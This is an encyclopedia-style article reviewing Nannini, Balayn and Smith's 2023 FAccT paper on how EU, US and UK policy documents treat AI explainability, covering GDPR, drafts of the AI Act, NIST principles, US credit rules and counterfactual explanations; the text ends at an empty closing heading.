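# "Explainability in AI Policies": the 2023 review by Nannini, Balayn and Smith

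## The paper, its authors and its method

*Explainability in AI Policies* (2023), by Luca Nannini, Agathe Balayn and Adam Leon Smith, reviews what public bodies in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had written about explaining artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and even the people who build them often cannot tell why a system produced a particular output. Governments have responded with strategies, guidelines and draft laws that call for "explainable" AI. The authors collected such documents, along with technical standards, and compared them with what researchers knew about explanations. Their main finding is that policymakers worked with coarse notions of explanation. The documents rarely specified what counts as an explanation, who should receive it or how good it has to be, and so left much to the companies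 that would provide it.

The review is on pages 1198 to 1212 of the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which met in Chicago from 12 to 15 June 2023. Nannini and colleagues posted a preprint in April, and their survey of standards describes them as they stood in February.

Nannini was a doctoral student at the University of Santiago de Compostela who did his research at Minsait, a Spanish IT company. His project was one of eleven in the EU-funded doctoral network that Alonso-Moral describes in *The NL4XAI program*. The network worked on AI systems that explain themselves in natural language. Balayn was completing a doctorate in computer science at Delft University of Technology and became a postdoctoral researcher there in April 2023, according to her *Curriculum Vitae*. Smith was chief technology officer of the firm Dragonfly. A speaker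 biography from about the same time, in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions*, also lists him as a convenor and project leader in SC 42, the joint AI standards committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC.

### Explanations, and the people who need them

The authors found no consensus among standards experts on what "explainability" and "interpretability" mean, so they chose their own definitions. Explainability is the ability to communicate useful information about how a complex algorithm works internally. Interpretability is a person's ability to understand directly how a system turns inputs into outputs. Direct understanding gets harder as models grow, because more features and settings interact.

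A year before the review, Nannini told Mueller in *5 Q’s for Luca Nannini, Explainable AI researcher* that interpretability is an intrinsic property of a system, while explainability concerns a user's understanding in a given context. "Explainability in AI Policies" instead describes interpretability in terms of a person's understanding. Since one researcher's usage changed within a year, it is not very surprising that dozens of public bodies did not agree on the terms.

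Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds and tests methods for explaining AI systems. Some models need no separate explanation because their structure is simple enough to read. Nannini (2024) counts decision trees, rule lists and linear regression among such inherently interpretable models in his doctoral thesis, *Explainability in Process Mining*. For example, a bank might sort loan applications with a short list of rules, one of which rejects anyone who missed a payment in the past year. Anyone who reads that rule can see why an applicant who missed a payment was rejected.

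The bank can't read a large neural network in the same way, so it has to compute an explanation after the fact, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. LIME, a well-known method, makes many slight changes to an applicant's data, records the network's output each time and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model indicates which features most affected the output for that application. LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works with any kind of model. Other post-hoc methods depend on the design of a particular type of model. Some, for instance, trace an output back through a network's layers to the input features.

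LIME's explanations are local, meaning they concern a single output. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for example that income generally counts for more than age. A counterfactual explanation, which is usually local, states what change in the input would have changed the output. If f is the model and x is the applicant's data, the method searches for an x′ that differs from x as little as possible while f(x′) differs from f(x). The applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan had she earned 200 euros more a month, but she would still not know how the network weighs income in general.

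A post-hoc explanation can also be wrong about the model. The authors list fidelity, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, among the field's main difficulties, along with the shortage of usable benchmarks for comparing explanations. LIME's simple model may match the network well around one applicant and badly around another. An inherently interpretable model avoids this problem because the model is itself the explanation. The legal scholars Babic and Cohen (2023) call post-hoc algorithms "insincere-by-design" because they supply their reasons afterwards, and consider them often of very little value to legislators. That verdict is harsh, since a counterfactual that holds for the actual model can be good information. But a legal duty to "explain" means different things depending on which kind of explanation satisfies it. *Explainable AI Policy*, a later policy paper,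 describes the choice between post-hoc methods and inherently interpretable models as a question often overlooked in policy.

The right explanation also depends on who receives it, a point the authors take from research on human-computer interaction. A developer trying to find faults may look for signs that the network relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. An auditor must judge whether the system is ready for use, and one applicant's counterfactual is little help with that. The rejected applicant is a "decision subject", the authors' term for an affected person. She needs grounds to contest the decision or a way to get a better one next time. Whether these people can use an explanation also depends on its complexity and completeness, whether they can interact with it, and whether it is text or an image. In user studies that the authors cite, people misread explanations, took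 them as confirming what they already believed, or put too much trust in the numbers.

### From official websites to a gap analysis

The authors gathered their documents from official websites. For the EU, these included the European Commission's digital strategy pages, the legal database EUR-Lex and the sites of the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For the US, they used the sites of the White House, the National Security Commission on AI and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency without regulatory powers. For the UK, they used the sites of the government, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

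The authors sorted the documents they found into four types. Communications are public statements about AI strategy. Reports are in-depth studies and surveys, but the authors also included official guidance in this group. Regulations are binding rules, along with drafts and proposals. Standards are technical specifications. A document had to be relevant, and enough of it had to be available. The second requirement limited which standards they could include, because a committee may disclose only the title and expected date of a text it is still drafting. The authors used only documents from 2018 onwards, in their latest versions. They excluded passages where "explanation" had no direct connection with an AI system, such as auditing rules that require people to justify business conduct to other people.

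The analysis had two stages. In the first, a thematic comparison, the authors looked for ideas that recurred across the documents, including explainability and related notions such as transparency and trustworthiness, and noted where the documents agreed or diverged. This already revealed some gaps. In the second, a gap analysis, they compared the themes with research on algorithms, human-computer interaction and ethics, and noted where policy and research did not match. For example, there would be a gap if a government strategy called for explainable AI without saying who the explanations were for, when researchers had found that developers and affected people need different ones.

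The authors do not give totals for their corpus. The two tables in their appendix list 32 entries for policy documents and 16 for standards work. Three NIST publications appear in both tables, so there are 45 distinct entries.

| Area | Communications | Reports | Regulations | Standards work | Distinct entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| US | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 (all also under reports) | 10 |
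| UK | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| International | – | – | – | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 7 | 16 | 45 |

Little of this is binding law. Legislators had enacted only three of the seven regulations: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 and the US National AI Initiative Act. The other four were drafts or proposals, and two of those are successive versions of the EU AI Act. Listing both is a reasonable exception to the rule about latest versions, because the authors wanted to show what had changed between them. Seven of the 16 standards listed were still unpublished.

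### What such a design can support

The authors describe their analysis as rigorous and comprehensive, and Balayn classifies the paper as a systematic literature review. Readers usually expect such a review to explain how the reviewers searched and what they excluded. Nannini and colleagues do not give their search terms, their criteria for relevance, or the number of documents they examined and excluded. For the thematic comparison, they report no coding scheme (a list of labels for sorting passages into themes) and no check on whether two people would label the same passage alike. Another team could not repeat the study from this description.

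The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. The authors present the appendix as the complete list of documents reviewed, yet caption the policy table "non-exhaustive". They also discuss several texts that appear in neither table, including amendments from European Parliament committees and the 2016 funding call with which DARPA, the US defence research agency, launched its explainable AI programme. The call is older than the 2018 cut-off. In one passage the authors swap the numbers of two NIST reports, so it is safer to look these up by title.

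The review's claims about individual documents depend very little on a coding scheme, because readers can check them against the source. When Nannini, Balayn and Smith write that a particular article of the draft AI Act leaves a choice to the provider, a reader can open the draft and check. The same is true when they find that a given framework names explainability without describing any method for achieving it. Most of the review's useful content consists of claims like these.

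Statements about policy in general have weaker support. The authors write that policies are "often" informed by coarse notions, but they do not count how often, and without knowing how they selected the documents, one cannot tell whether the 45 entries are typical of a larger body of texts. The uneven mix shown in the table also weakens comparisons between jurisdictions. The corpus contains four EU regulations and only one British one, so some of the contrast between European lawmaking and British guidance may come from the selection, though much of it surely reflects the law at the time. The authors also suggest possible reasons for the coarse notions, such as governments' wish to use explanations mainly to manage risk. They are right to present these only as possibilities, because one cannot tell from published documents why officials wrote them as they did.

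The authors also judge very different documents by much the same criteria. More than half of the corpus consists of communications and reports. A one-sentence promise of explainable AI is arguably enough in a strategy paper, where nobody would look for a definition of fidelity. In a statute, the same vagueness leaves companies unsure what they must do and affected people unsure what they can demand. The criticism that the documents are too coarse therefore matters most for the seven regulations and the standards meant to fill them in, and much less for the 13 communications.

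The research side of the comparison also rests on the authors' judgement. They do not explain how they chose the studies they measured policy against, and some are their own, including an experiment by Balayn and others on whether explanations help developers find bugs in computer vision models. Three of the standards entries come from SC 42, a committee in which Smith held office, so he was assessing his own committee's work. His position may well have helped with texts that outsiders could not yet read, and nothing in the paper suggests that it softened the criticism.

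The authors acknowledge limits of scope. They left out every jurisdiction beyond the three, including other G20 members and countries that are affected by AI policy but have little say in it. They did not examine how industry associations, civil society organisations and academic experts help shape the rules. They also did not cover data and platform laws, trade secrets or privacy as subjects in their own right, although all of these affect what a company will disclose in practice. They warn that many of their documents were unfinished. By the count above, 11 of the 45 entries were draft laws or unpublished standards, including the texts most likely to produce precise requirements. The version of the AI Act they call the "final draft" dates from November 2022, before the EU institutions had begun to negotiate with one another over the law.

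## What the policy documents said about explanation, 2016 to early 2023

### The disputed right in the GDPR

By early 2023, lawyers had spent years arguing over whether the GDPR, which was adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, already gave people in the EU a right to an explanation. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, for instance where the person has consented. Under Article 15(1)(h), people can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the envisaged consequences for them.

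Neither article contains the word "explanation". A company that relies on one of the exceptions must offer safeguards. Article 22(3) lists human intervention and a chance for the person to express her view and contest the decision, according to a 2018 post on the University of Oxford law faculty's blog. Only Recital 71 adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" (ISW Legal, *GDPR Recitals*). Recitals are the introductory paragraphs of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but a recital can't create a right by itself.

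Sceptics concluded that the GDPR gave no right to an explanation. They read Article 15 as a right to general information about a system, so a bank might tell applicants what kinds of data it uses without telling a rejected applicant why it refused her. They also pointed out that Article 22 is narrow, since a bank may avoid it by having an employee take part in the decision. Supporters of the right replied that information is hardly "meaningful" if the applicant cannot use it to contest the refusal, which the GDPR entitles her to do. The Oxford post adds that a bank can only tell people its criteria if it knows them, and to that extent its algorithm may not be a black box.

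The supporters seem to have the stronger argument about the law's purpose, but even their reading leaves open what an explanation must contain. Nannini and colleagues make the same criticism, arguing that the GDPR sets no baseline for the type of explanation or for when it is sufficient, and so offers people an illusion of remedy. The EU's Court of Justice had not settled the matter when they wrote. They describe Recital 71 as if it merely repeated Article 22, and never mention that the explanation appears only in the recital, although much of the dispute was about that detail.

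### From "explicability" to the AI Act

The European Commission's first AI strategy, in 2018, treated explainability as a general aim. The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence made the first detailed attempt to address it in the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which used the word "explicability". According to Nannini and colleagues, the group wanted people to be able to understand and challenge a system's capabilities (how it is built and what it does), their purpose, and how and why the system reaches its decisions. The Commission's 2020 White Paper barely mentioned explainability.

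The experts separated technical explainability, meaning that people can understand and trace a system's decisions, from a broader kind that includes the reasons for its design. A bank could meet the technical requirement by explaining a refusal, but to meet the broader one it would also have to explain why it uses the system and why it built it that way. The experts said that explanations should suit the recipient's expertise and that the need for them depends on the risk involved. The guidelines are not binding, but their description of explainability is fuller than the legal wording that followed.

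The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 13(1) required providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough "to enable users to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately". A "user" in this draft is a deployer, which in the loan example is the bank. The bank would receive instructions with "concise, complete, correct and clear information", but the applicant would receive nothing under this article. The Commission asked for "an appropriate type and degree" of transparency but did not define how much was sufficient, which left that decision to the provider.

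The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then each prepared its own position. Nannini and colleagues attribute the revisions to the Commission, although the committees they cite belong to Parliament and the Council. Parliament's two lead committees published a draft report in April 2022. The explanations that Nannini and colleagues found in it are for inspectors, since it would let Commission officials enter a provider's premises and request explanations about its systems.

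Parliament's legal affairs committee went much further for affected people. It approved its opinion by 17 votes to one, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022). Amendment 150 in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2022) would have added an Article 69c, "Right to an explanation". It would have covered decisions based on an AI system's output if a person considered their legal effects harmful to her rights or well-being. She would have received "a clear and meaningful explanation" with the decision, covering the system's role in the procedure, the main parameters of the decision and the input data. The right would have applied to every AI system under the Act, not just high-risk ones, unless she had freely consented to go without an explanation or other laws restricted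 the right and provided different safeguards.

Several other amendments supported this right. Providers would have to use all available technical means to make outputs interpretable, so that a bank could explain its decisions to applicants. They would also have to state in their instructions how far the system can explain its decisions. An applicant who received no explanation could complain to a supervisory authority, which would have six months to decide.

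In a proposed recital, the committee also accepted that some systems cannot give any explanation beyond the initial input data. Such systems should "clearly state that an explanation cannot be provided", and authorities should take this into account when they handle complaints. A bank could perhaps have bought an opaque system and told applicants that no explanation was possible. The duty to use all available technical means would have made that harder to defend, but the committee did not say whether the duty or the recital should prevail.

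Nannini and colleagues place the new right in Article 69, which deals with voluntary codes of conduct. The slip is understandable, because the committee's own cross-references are inconsistent and point to Articles 68a to 68c. Nannini and colleagues make a more important error when they write that the committee's revisions were not included in the "final draft" of November 2022, which was the Council's negotiating position. The committee had addressed its amendments to Parliament's lead committees, so their absence from the Council's text does not mean that anyone had rejected them.

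According to the cover note to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), ministers were to approve the text on 6 December, and Parliament's lead committees would not vote until the following year.

The Council changed the wording of Article 13(1). Transparency now had to enable users "to understand and use the system appropriately", with no mention of interpreting its output. A bank might learn from a manual how a system works in general and still be unable to make sense of one applicant's score. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the changes weakened explainability and shifted the focus to traceability and oversight. That is broadly fair for Article 13, but they go too far when they describe interpretation under Article 14(4)(c) as merely a possibility. The people who oversee a high-risk system must still be in a position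 "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Council only made interpretation tools an example of how they might do this.

The Council of the EU's version added Article 63(11), under which anyone with reason to think that somebody had infringed the Act could complain to a market surveillance authority. However, a refused applicant would need grounds for suspicion, and nobody was required to give her the explanation that might provide them.

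The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 (Nannini and colleagues give this date in their references, but their text says October). The proposal concerned people who sue for damage involving an AI system and must establish what caused it, which is hard when the system is opaque. As Nannini and colleagues describe it, a court could order the disclosure of proportionate evidence about a high-risk system, such as logs, documentation and datasets. Nobody would have to apply an XAI method, so the claimant's own experts would presumably have to explain the system from that evidence.

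### US research and voluntary frameworks

A 2016 call from the US agency DARPA opened what Nannini and colleagues describe as the first research programme in XAI. US strategy documents from the following years contain much less on explanation. President Trump's executive order of February 2019 was mainly about research and competitiveness, and called for transparent AI only in general terms. In 2020 the White House budget office advised agencies that AI systems should be auditable and explainable. It proposed to achieve this through impact analyses, public consultation and risk assessments rather than XAI methods.

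NIST went into far more depth in two papers published in 2021. NISTIR 8367, from April, is about psychology. NISTIR 8312, from September, sets out four principles for explainable AI. Nannini and colleagues swap the two numbers in their text but not in their tables, perhaps because the later paper has the lower number. Work on that paper had started earlier, and Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) released a draft the year before it was published.

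In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (April 2021), Broniatowski argued that explanation and interpretation are different mental processes. An explanation describes the mechanism behind an output. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and the user's goals, so that she can make a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that its software detected irregular fuel flow. The driver's interpretation is that she should take the car to a mechanic. Explanations are typically more useful to technical staff who need to find faults.

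Nannini and colleagues call this distinction loose, which is odd because it is Broniatowski's central argument. The distinction also conflicts with their vocabulary, because Broniatowski would count as explanation the direct understanding that they call interpretability. A lawmaker who took definitions from both papers could require the opposite of what she intended.

Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these requirements:

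- **Explanation:** the system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions for which it was designed, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

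The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so a system can satisfy it with reasons that are wrong or unintelligible. Explanation accuracy, which is close to what XAI researchers call fidelity, does not depend on whether the decision was right. A bank's system might refuse a reliable borrower and still accurately describe how it reached that decision. Accuracy can conflict with meaningfulness, since a full technical account may be useless to the applicant and a short one may leave out much of what the system did. Under the knowledge limits principle, a bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy, and that some AI systems may not need explanations.

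Nannini and colleagues write that the psychology paper informed the four principles. That order is doubtful because the principles were already in draft in 2020, but Broniatowski also co-wrote the principles, so each document may have influenced the other.

Congress had meanwhile asked NIST for a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which the agency published in January 2023. The framework lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and refers to the two papers. Nannini and colleagues found no description of explanation methods in it and no requirements for particular users or contexts. Its practical steps include assessing explainability when an organisation evaluates a system ("Measure 2.9").

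Two other US documents focused more on affected people. The White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022. Under its principle of "Notice and Explanation", people should receive valid explanations of automated decisions, adapted to the purpose, the audience and the level of risk. The Blueprint was not binding. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill, would have required companies to assess the impact of their automated decision systems, including what they tell people about the features that contributed to a decision. Companies would also have had to ask stakeholders how to improve a system's explainability, and submit documentation to the Federal Trade Commission. Congress had not passed the bill when Nannini and colleagues wrote their review.

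### The credit rule missing from the review

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor to "disclose the principal reasons for denying an application" and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Broniatowski quotes this rule on the first page of his paper, and Phillips and colleagues cite the Fair Credit Reporting Act in a footnote on laws that call for reasons behind decisions. Nannini and colleagues had both papers in their corpus but mention neither Act.

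Their selection rules probably explain this, since the credit rule is much older than 2018 and applies regardless of how the lender reaches its decision. But a May 2022 circular from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have been suitable. It confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give applicants specific reasons.

This is a serious omission, because the credit rule has much of what Nannini and colleagues found missing elsewhere. It binds lenders, who must give the affected person an explanation of her own case. They must describe the factors "actually" considered, which amounts to a legal requirement of fidelity. A lender that took its reasons from a poor LIME approximation could break the rule even if the reasons sounded sensible. No binding EU text in the corpus is as specific. Nannini and colleagues describe US regulation as focused largely on innovation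 rather than on protecting rights, but that description is misleading for credit.

### British guidance

After Brexit the UK kept the GDPR's provisions on automated decisions in its own law, so the dispute over the right to an explanation carried over. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute added guidance, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, which Nannini and colleagues call the first comprehensive government report on the definition, methods, process and impact of AI explainability. Its three parts are for compliance teams, technical teams and management. Under the name Project ExplAIn, the two bodies also held workshops and produced workbooks to help organisations apply the guidance. All of this is for the organisations that give explanations, and an applicant can enforce only the data protection law behind the guidance, not the guidance itself.

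In November 2021 the government published an algorithmic transparency standard, a template for departments and other public bodies to record information about the algorithmic tools they use. A resident could learn from such a record that her council uses a tool to sort applications, but not why hers was turned down. The standard does not cover private companies such as banks.

### Standards, mostly still in draft

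Technical standards could supply some of the precision the laws lack. Under Article 40 of the proposed AI Act, authorities would presume that a system meets the law's requirements if it conforms to the harmonised standards covering them. A standard could therefore settle in practice what "sufficiently transparent" means. In December 2022 the Commission sent a draft request for such standards to CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 works on AI. The committee can write its own standards or adopt international ones from ISO and IEC. ETSI, the third European standards body, was also preparing documents to support the Act, and the engineers' association IEEE had several projects of its own.

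Very little of this was ready in February 2023. JTC 21 had only a proposal on explainability. SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee, had published a technical report in 2020 that surveys explanation methods as one way to reduce the vulnerabilities of AI systems. The committee's document on explainability methods for different stakeholders was due in 2024, and its taxonomy of transparency information in 2025. ETSI was about to approve a report on "explicability and transparency" and had proposed another on the traceability of AI models. Nannini and colleagues number both ETSI reports 007 in their text, but the traceability report is 010, as their table shows.

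IEEE had finished a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. Its guide to XAI techniques was overdue, and a separate IEEE group planned to publish a standard in July 2024 on what a system must do to count as explainable. Nannini and colleagues list IEEE P7003, on algorithmic bias, as published in 2017, but the project only began that year, and the "P" marks a draft. Counting P7003, eight of their 16 standards entries were unpublished, one more than their table shows.

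The experts were still discussing basic terms. In January 2023 the UK's AI Standards Hub brought 20 specialists from government and industry together for a day to discuss the definitions of explainability, interpretability and transparency, and prepared a written contribution for SC 42. The main texts of the period differ in their wording and in whom they serve:

| Text | Word used | Recipient | Subject | Binding in February 2023? |
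|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | "meaningful information" | Affected person | Logic and consequences of an automated decision | Yes |
| GDPR, Recital 71 | "explanation" | Affected person | The decision reached | No, an aid to interpretation |
| Expert group guidelines, 2019 | "explicability" | Varies with expertise | Capabilities, purpose, decisions | No |
| AI Act proposal, Article 13, 2021 | "interpret" | Deployer | The system's output | No, draft |
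| European Parliament committee, Article 69c, 2022 | "explanation" | Affected person | System's role, main parameters, input data | No, proposed amendment |
| Council of the EU text, Article 13, 2022 | "understand" | Deployer | The system | No, negotiating position |
| US Regulation B | "principal reasons" | Refused credit applicant | Factors actually considered | Yes |
| Phillips and colleagues, 2021 | "explanation" | Intended recipients | Outputs or processes | No |
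| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | "explanation" | Affected person | The automated decision | No |
| UK guidance, 2020 | "explaining" | Affected person, through the organisation | Decisions made with AI | No |

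## The gaps the authors found and what they recommended

Nannini and colleagues begin their argument with the differing vocabulary of these texts. If lawmakers do not define their terms, nobody can tell who should receive an explanation or what it is for. Policymakers then call for explanations as though reliable methods existed, and a provider free to choose among unreliable ones will probably pick the easiest. Each step in the argument rests on different research, and some are better supported than others.

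### From unclear terms to ethics-washing

Many of the documents' drafters do not specify whether they mean AI in general, machine learning or automated decision-making. The word "end-users" is also ambiguous. At a bank it might mean the employee who operates the system, or everyone who receives an explanation, including developers, auditors and the applicant. A bank could therefore fulfil a duty to inform "end-users" without telling the applicant anything. The review cites earlier work showing that developers and policymakers define AI systems differently. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) describes how regulators and XAI researchers likewise use "transparency" in different senses. This part of the review's argument is easy to check against the policy documents, which support it well.

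The authors also found that policymakers often don't specify who an explanation is for or what purpose it should serve. A good explanation depends on both, as well as on the field of use and the recipient's cultural background and familiarity with AI. Researchers haven't yet worked out how much each factor matters.

This complaint fits the strategy papers best. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, cites a survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability, so a passing mention was the norm. The complaint is much less fair to the expert guidance, since the EU's expert group and NIST both wanted explanations to suit their recipients. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office advises organisations in *Policies and procedures* to have clear rules on explaining AI-assisted decisions to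 individuals. Nannini and colleagues report most of this in their survey of the documents, but their later discussion is more sweeping.

The binding texts, the GDPR and the draft Article 13, each identify a recipient for explanations but don't specify what type of explanation that recipient needs. This leaves a gap, but a narrower one than the review's wording suggests.

The authors also argue that explainability is far from a "solved problem", despite what the policy documents imply. Explanation methods work only for particular kinds of data, tasks and algorithms. Most new ones are for deep learning, while many organisations still rely on older types of model. Existing methods often have low fidelity. Their results can change under small disturbances, including deliberate attacks, and they may fail to reveal that a model relies on an accidental pattern. One study the authors cite, by Bordt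 and others, found that post-hoc explanations fail in adversarial settings, where the giver and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests, such as a bank and an applicant it has refused.

O'Shaughnessy adds that data scientists typically run several methods and have no reliable way to choose between them when the results conflict. Researchers have proposed metrics for comparing explanations, but these are based on different ideas of explainability and can also conflict.

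Even a correctly computed explanation can mislead. In an example from Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease and wants to understand its output for one patient. SHAP, one of the most popular post-hoc methods, divides the prediction into one contribution Φ for each feature, plus the model's average prediction:

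f(x) = Φ₁(x) + … + Φ_d(x) + E(f(X))

The doctor could draw the wrong conclusion from a plot of the age contributions for similar patients, even though every number in it is right. The plot slopes upwards, which suggests that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. But when the researchers changed only the patient's age, the predicted risk went down. Changing the age can also change the contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot leaves those out.

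Nannini and colleagues connect such mistakes to known biases. People may read explanations as confirmation, trust them too much, or overestimate how well they understand a system (the illusion of explanatory depth). Developers can also make mistakes because they may not know which methods exist or how to apply them. The authors warn that a false explanation could be expensive for a company if an affected person later uses it as evidence in court.

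The authors argue that because the draft Article 13(1) gives providers discretion, uninterested ones may do the minimum. The risk is ethics-washing, which means claiming to follow ethical principles without adopting the practices that would give the claim substance. A bank could describe the most presentable parts of its data and design without telling a rejected applicant how to get a loan next time. It could also choose a convenient code of ethics over an internationally recognised standard.

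This step is plausible, especially since a company has a motive to disclose little if claimants can use its explanations against it, but it is the least well-supported. The studies the authors cite on missing incentives, lack of time and similar obstacles are about fairness, and they assume the findings also apply to explainability. The authors give no example of a company that gamed a duty to explain.

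### A refused loan

Günther and colleagues illustrate the problem well in a paper published more than three years after the review. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank gives her a counterfactual explanation, which is that her balance is too low and she should raise it to $14,000 before she reapplies. She works out that if her income rises to $55,000, she can save $5,000 a year and have the extra $10,000 by the age of 34.

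Her plan depends on assumptions the bank has not confirmed. One is monotonicity, meaning that a higher balance or income than the bank suggested will not count against her. Another is that the advice is stable and will still apply when she is two years older. She may also assume that the bank would give similar applicants similar advice.

Günther and colleagues state these conditions mathematically. Let f be the model's score, t the score needed for approval and x_C the counterfactual, here a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $14,000. The counterfactual is stable if there are limits l and u around it, one pair for each feature, such that f(x) ≥ t for every x between them. For this applicant, the limits must include an age of 34 and an income of $55,000. Monotonicity in the balance means that f stays at or above t however much she adds to it.

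Whether this is true depends on the bank's model. A random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, can have a very irregular boundary between approval and refusal. It might approve her at 32 with $14,000 and refuse her at 34 with the same balance. It might even refuse her with $15,000. The researchers prove that a counterfactual is uninformative, in a formal sense, if it is neither stable itself nor stable for applicants close to the original one. Monotonicity alone does not make such a counterfactual informative.

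Suppose the law requires an explanation to be "understandable", as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights recommends. The bank's letter easily meets that requirement, because anyone can understand an instruction to save another $10,000. But the requirement doesn't specify how long the advice must remain valid, which changes in her life would invalidate it, or whether the bank must check any of this before it sends the letter. Requiring fidelity might not help her either, because the letter is accurate about the model for the one set of circumstances it describes, and she will probably never be in exactly those circumstances.

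The researchers propose that the bank attach an "explanation card" stating which conclusions the applicant can draw. They made a sample card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The sample advice is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. The advice holds for any higher amount, as long as the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or a change in the number of dependants might.

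With such a card, the bank has to find out what its explanation is good for, which it can do because it has access to the model. The idea has not been tested on real applicants, and the authors leave user studies to future work. If a card shows that the advice is valid only within a tiny range, the applicant learns that it is nearly useless but gets no better advice. If the bank retrains its model before she reapplies, the card may no longer be valid.

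### The four recommendations

Nannini and colleagues end with four fairly short recommendations. One is that policymakers should define their terms, including the technology a document covers, what explainability means, which types of explanation count, and the purpose of explanations for each group of recipients. This is the most concrete recommendation, because someone drafting a law could use it as a checklist. The authors do not propose definitions for the law.

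They also want policymakers to consider how complex explainability is and how easily companies can game it. They recommend rules that are flexible enough to adapt to new research and "specific enough to enforce relevant constraints", but they don't say which parts of a rule should be fixed and which should stay open.

The authors also recommend that policy and research inform each other. They want researchers to pay more attention to the needs that policy documents reveal and to non-technical kinds of explanation. The authors propose no funding scheme or institution to bring this about. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) have since done work of this type. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, they combine expert judgements about explanation methods into a score for how well each method supports the Act's requirements.

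Finally, the authors want rules that can handle newer systems, such as generative models. They warn that a large language model may give false explanations, which could spread misinformation and damage trust in AI explanations generally. They also describe foundation models as aggregations of several AI systems, but a foundation model is usually a single large model that developers adapt to different uses. The warning about false explanations is more useful, but the recommendation mostly lists risks and doesn't suggest what a rule for generative models would require.

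None of the four recommendations includes model legal wording. The review also lacks a separate recommendation on accountability, although the abstract mentions one on allocating it to those who provide explanations. This omission is unfortunate because provider discretion is among the review's most serious complaints.

### Can a rule be both flexible and specific?

One could object to the review that vague duties are sensible while explanation methods are immature. According to *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024), the wording of the AI Act is abstract on purpose, so that it applies broadly, adapts to change and avoids loopholes. O'Shaughnessy points out that explanation methods develop faster than legislators can usually act. A law that required LIME by name might force companies to keep using it after researchers had found a better method.

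He also describes flexible guidance that goes into depth. SR 11-7, issued by US financial regulators, is 21 pages of non-binding guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. It recommends "effective challenge", in which independent staff with enough expertise and influence question a model at every stage. No single test has to be decisive, so a bank can compare the results of several imperfect explanation methods, which suits the methods as they are now. But SR 11-7 is for banks under close supervision, and it does not provide refused applicants with an explanation.

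*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) takes the opposing view. It suggests that precise guidance, even if partly wrong, might have been better than none, because companies otherwise have to guess what the AI Act requires. This seems right for companies that want to comply, but less clearly so for affected people, who could end up with a precisely specified but useless explanation.

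US credit law suggests a way to combine the two. Regulation B requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a refusal and to include every principal one. According to the official notes, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The notes describe one method, which is to pick the factors where the applicant scored furthest below the average, but they accept others. Lenders can therefore choose how to meet the requirement, which is probably why a rule from the 1970s could still apply to machine learning. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 circular warned that explanations based on approximate models might not be accurate enough, which put many post-hoc methods in doubt.

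The results are mixed, though. O'Shaughnessy reports that the rules may lead lenders to prefer more interpretable models for important decisions, which would be a considerable success. Other analysts find that the notices rarely help consumers do anything. Regulation B doesn't require lenders to describe exactly how each factor affected the application, so the applicant with $4,000 might learn only that her balance was too low.

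### Experiments with more detailed policy

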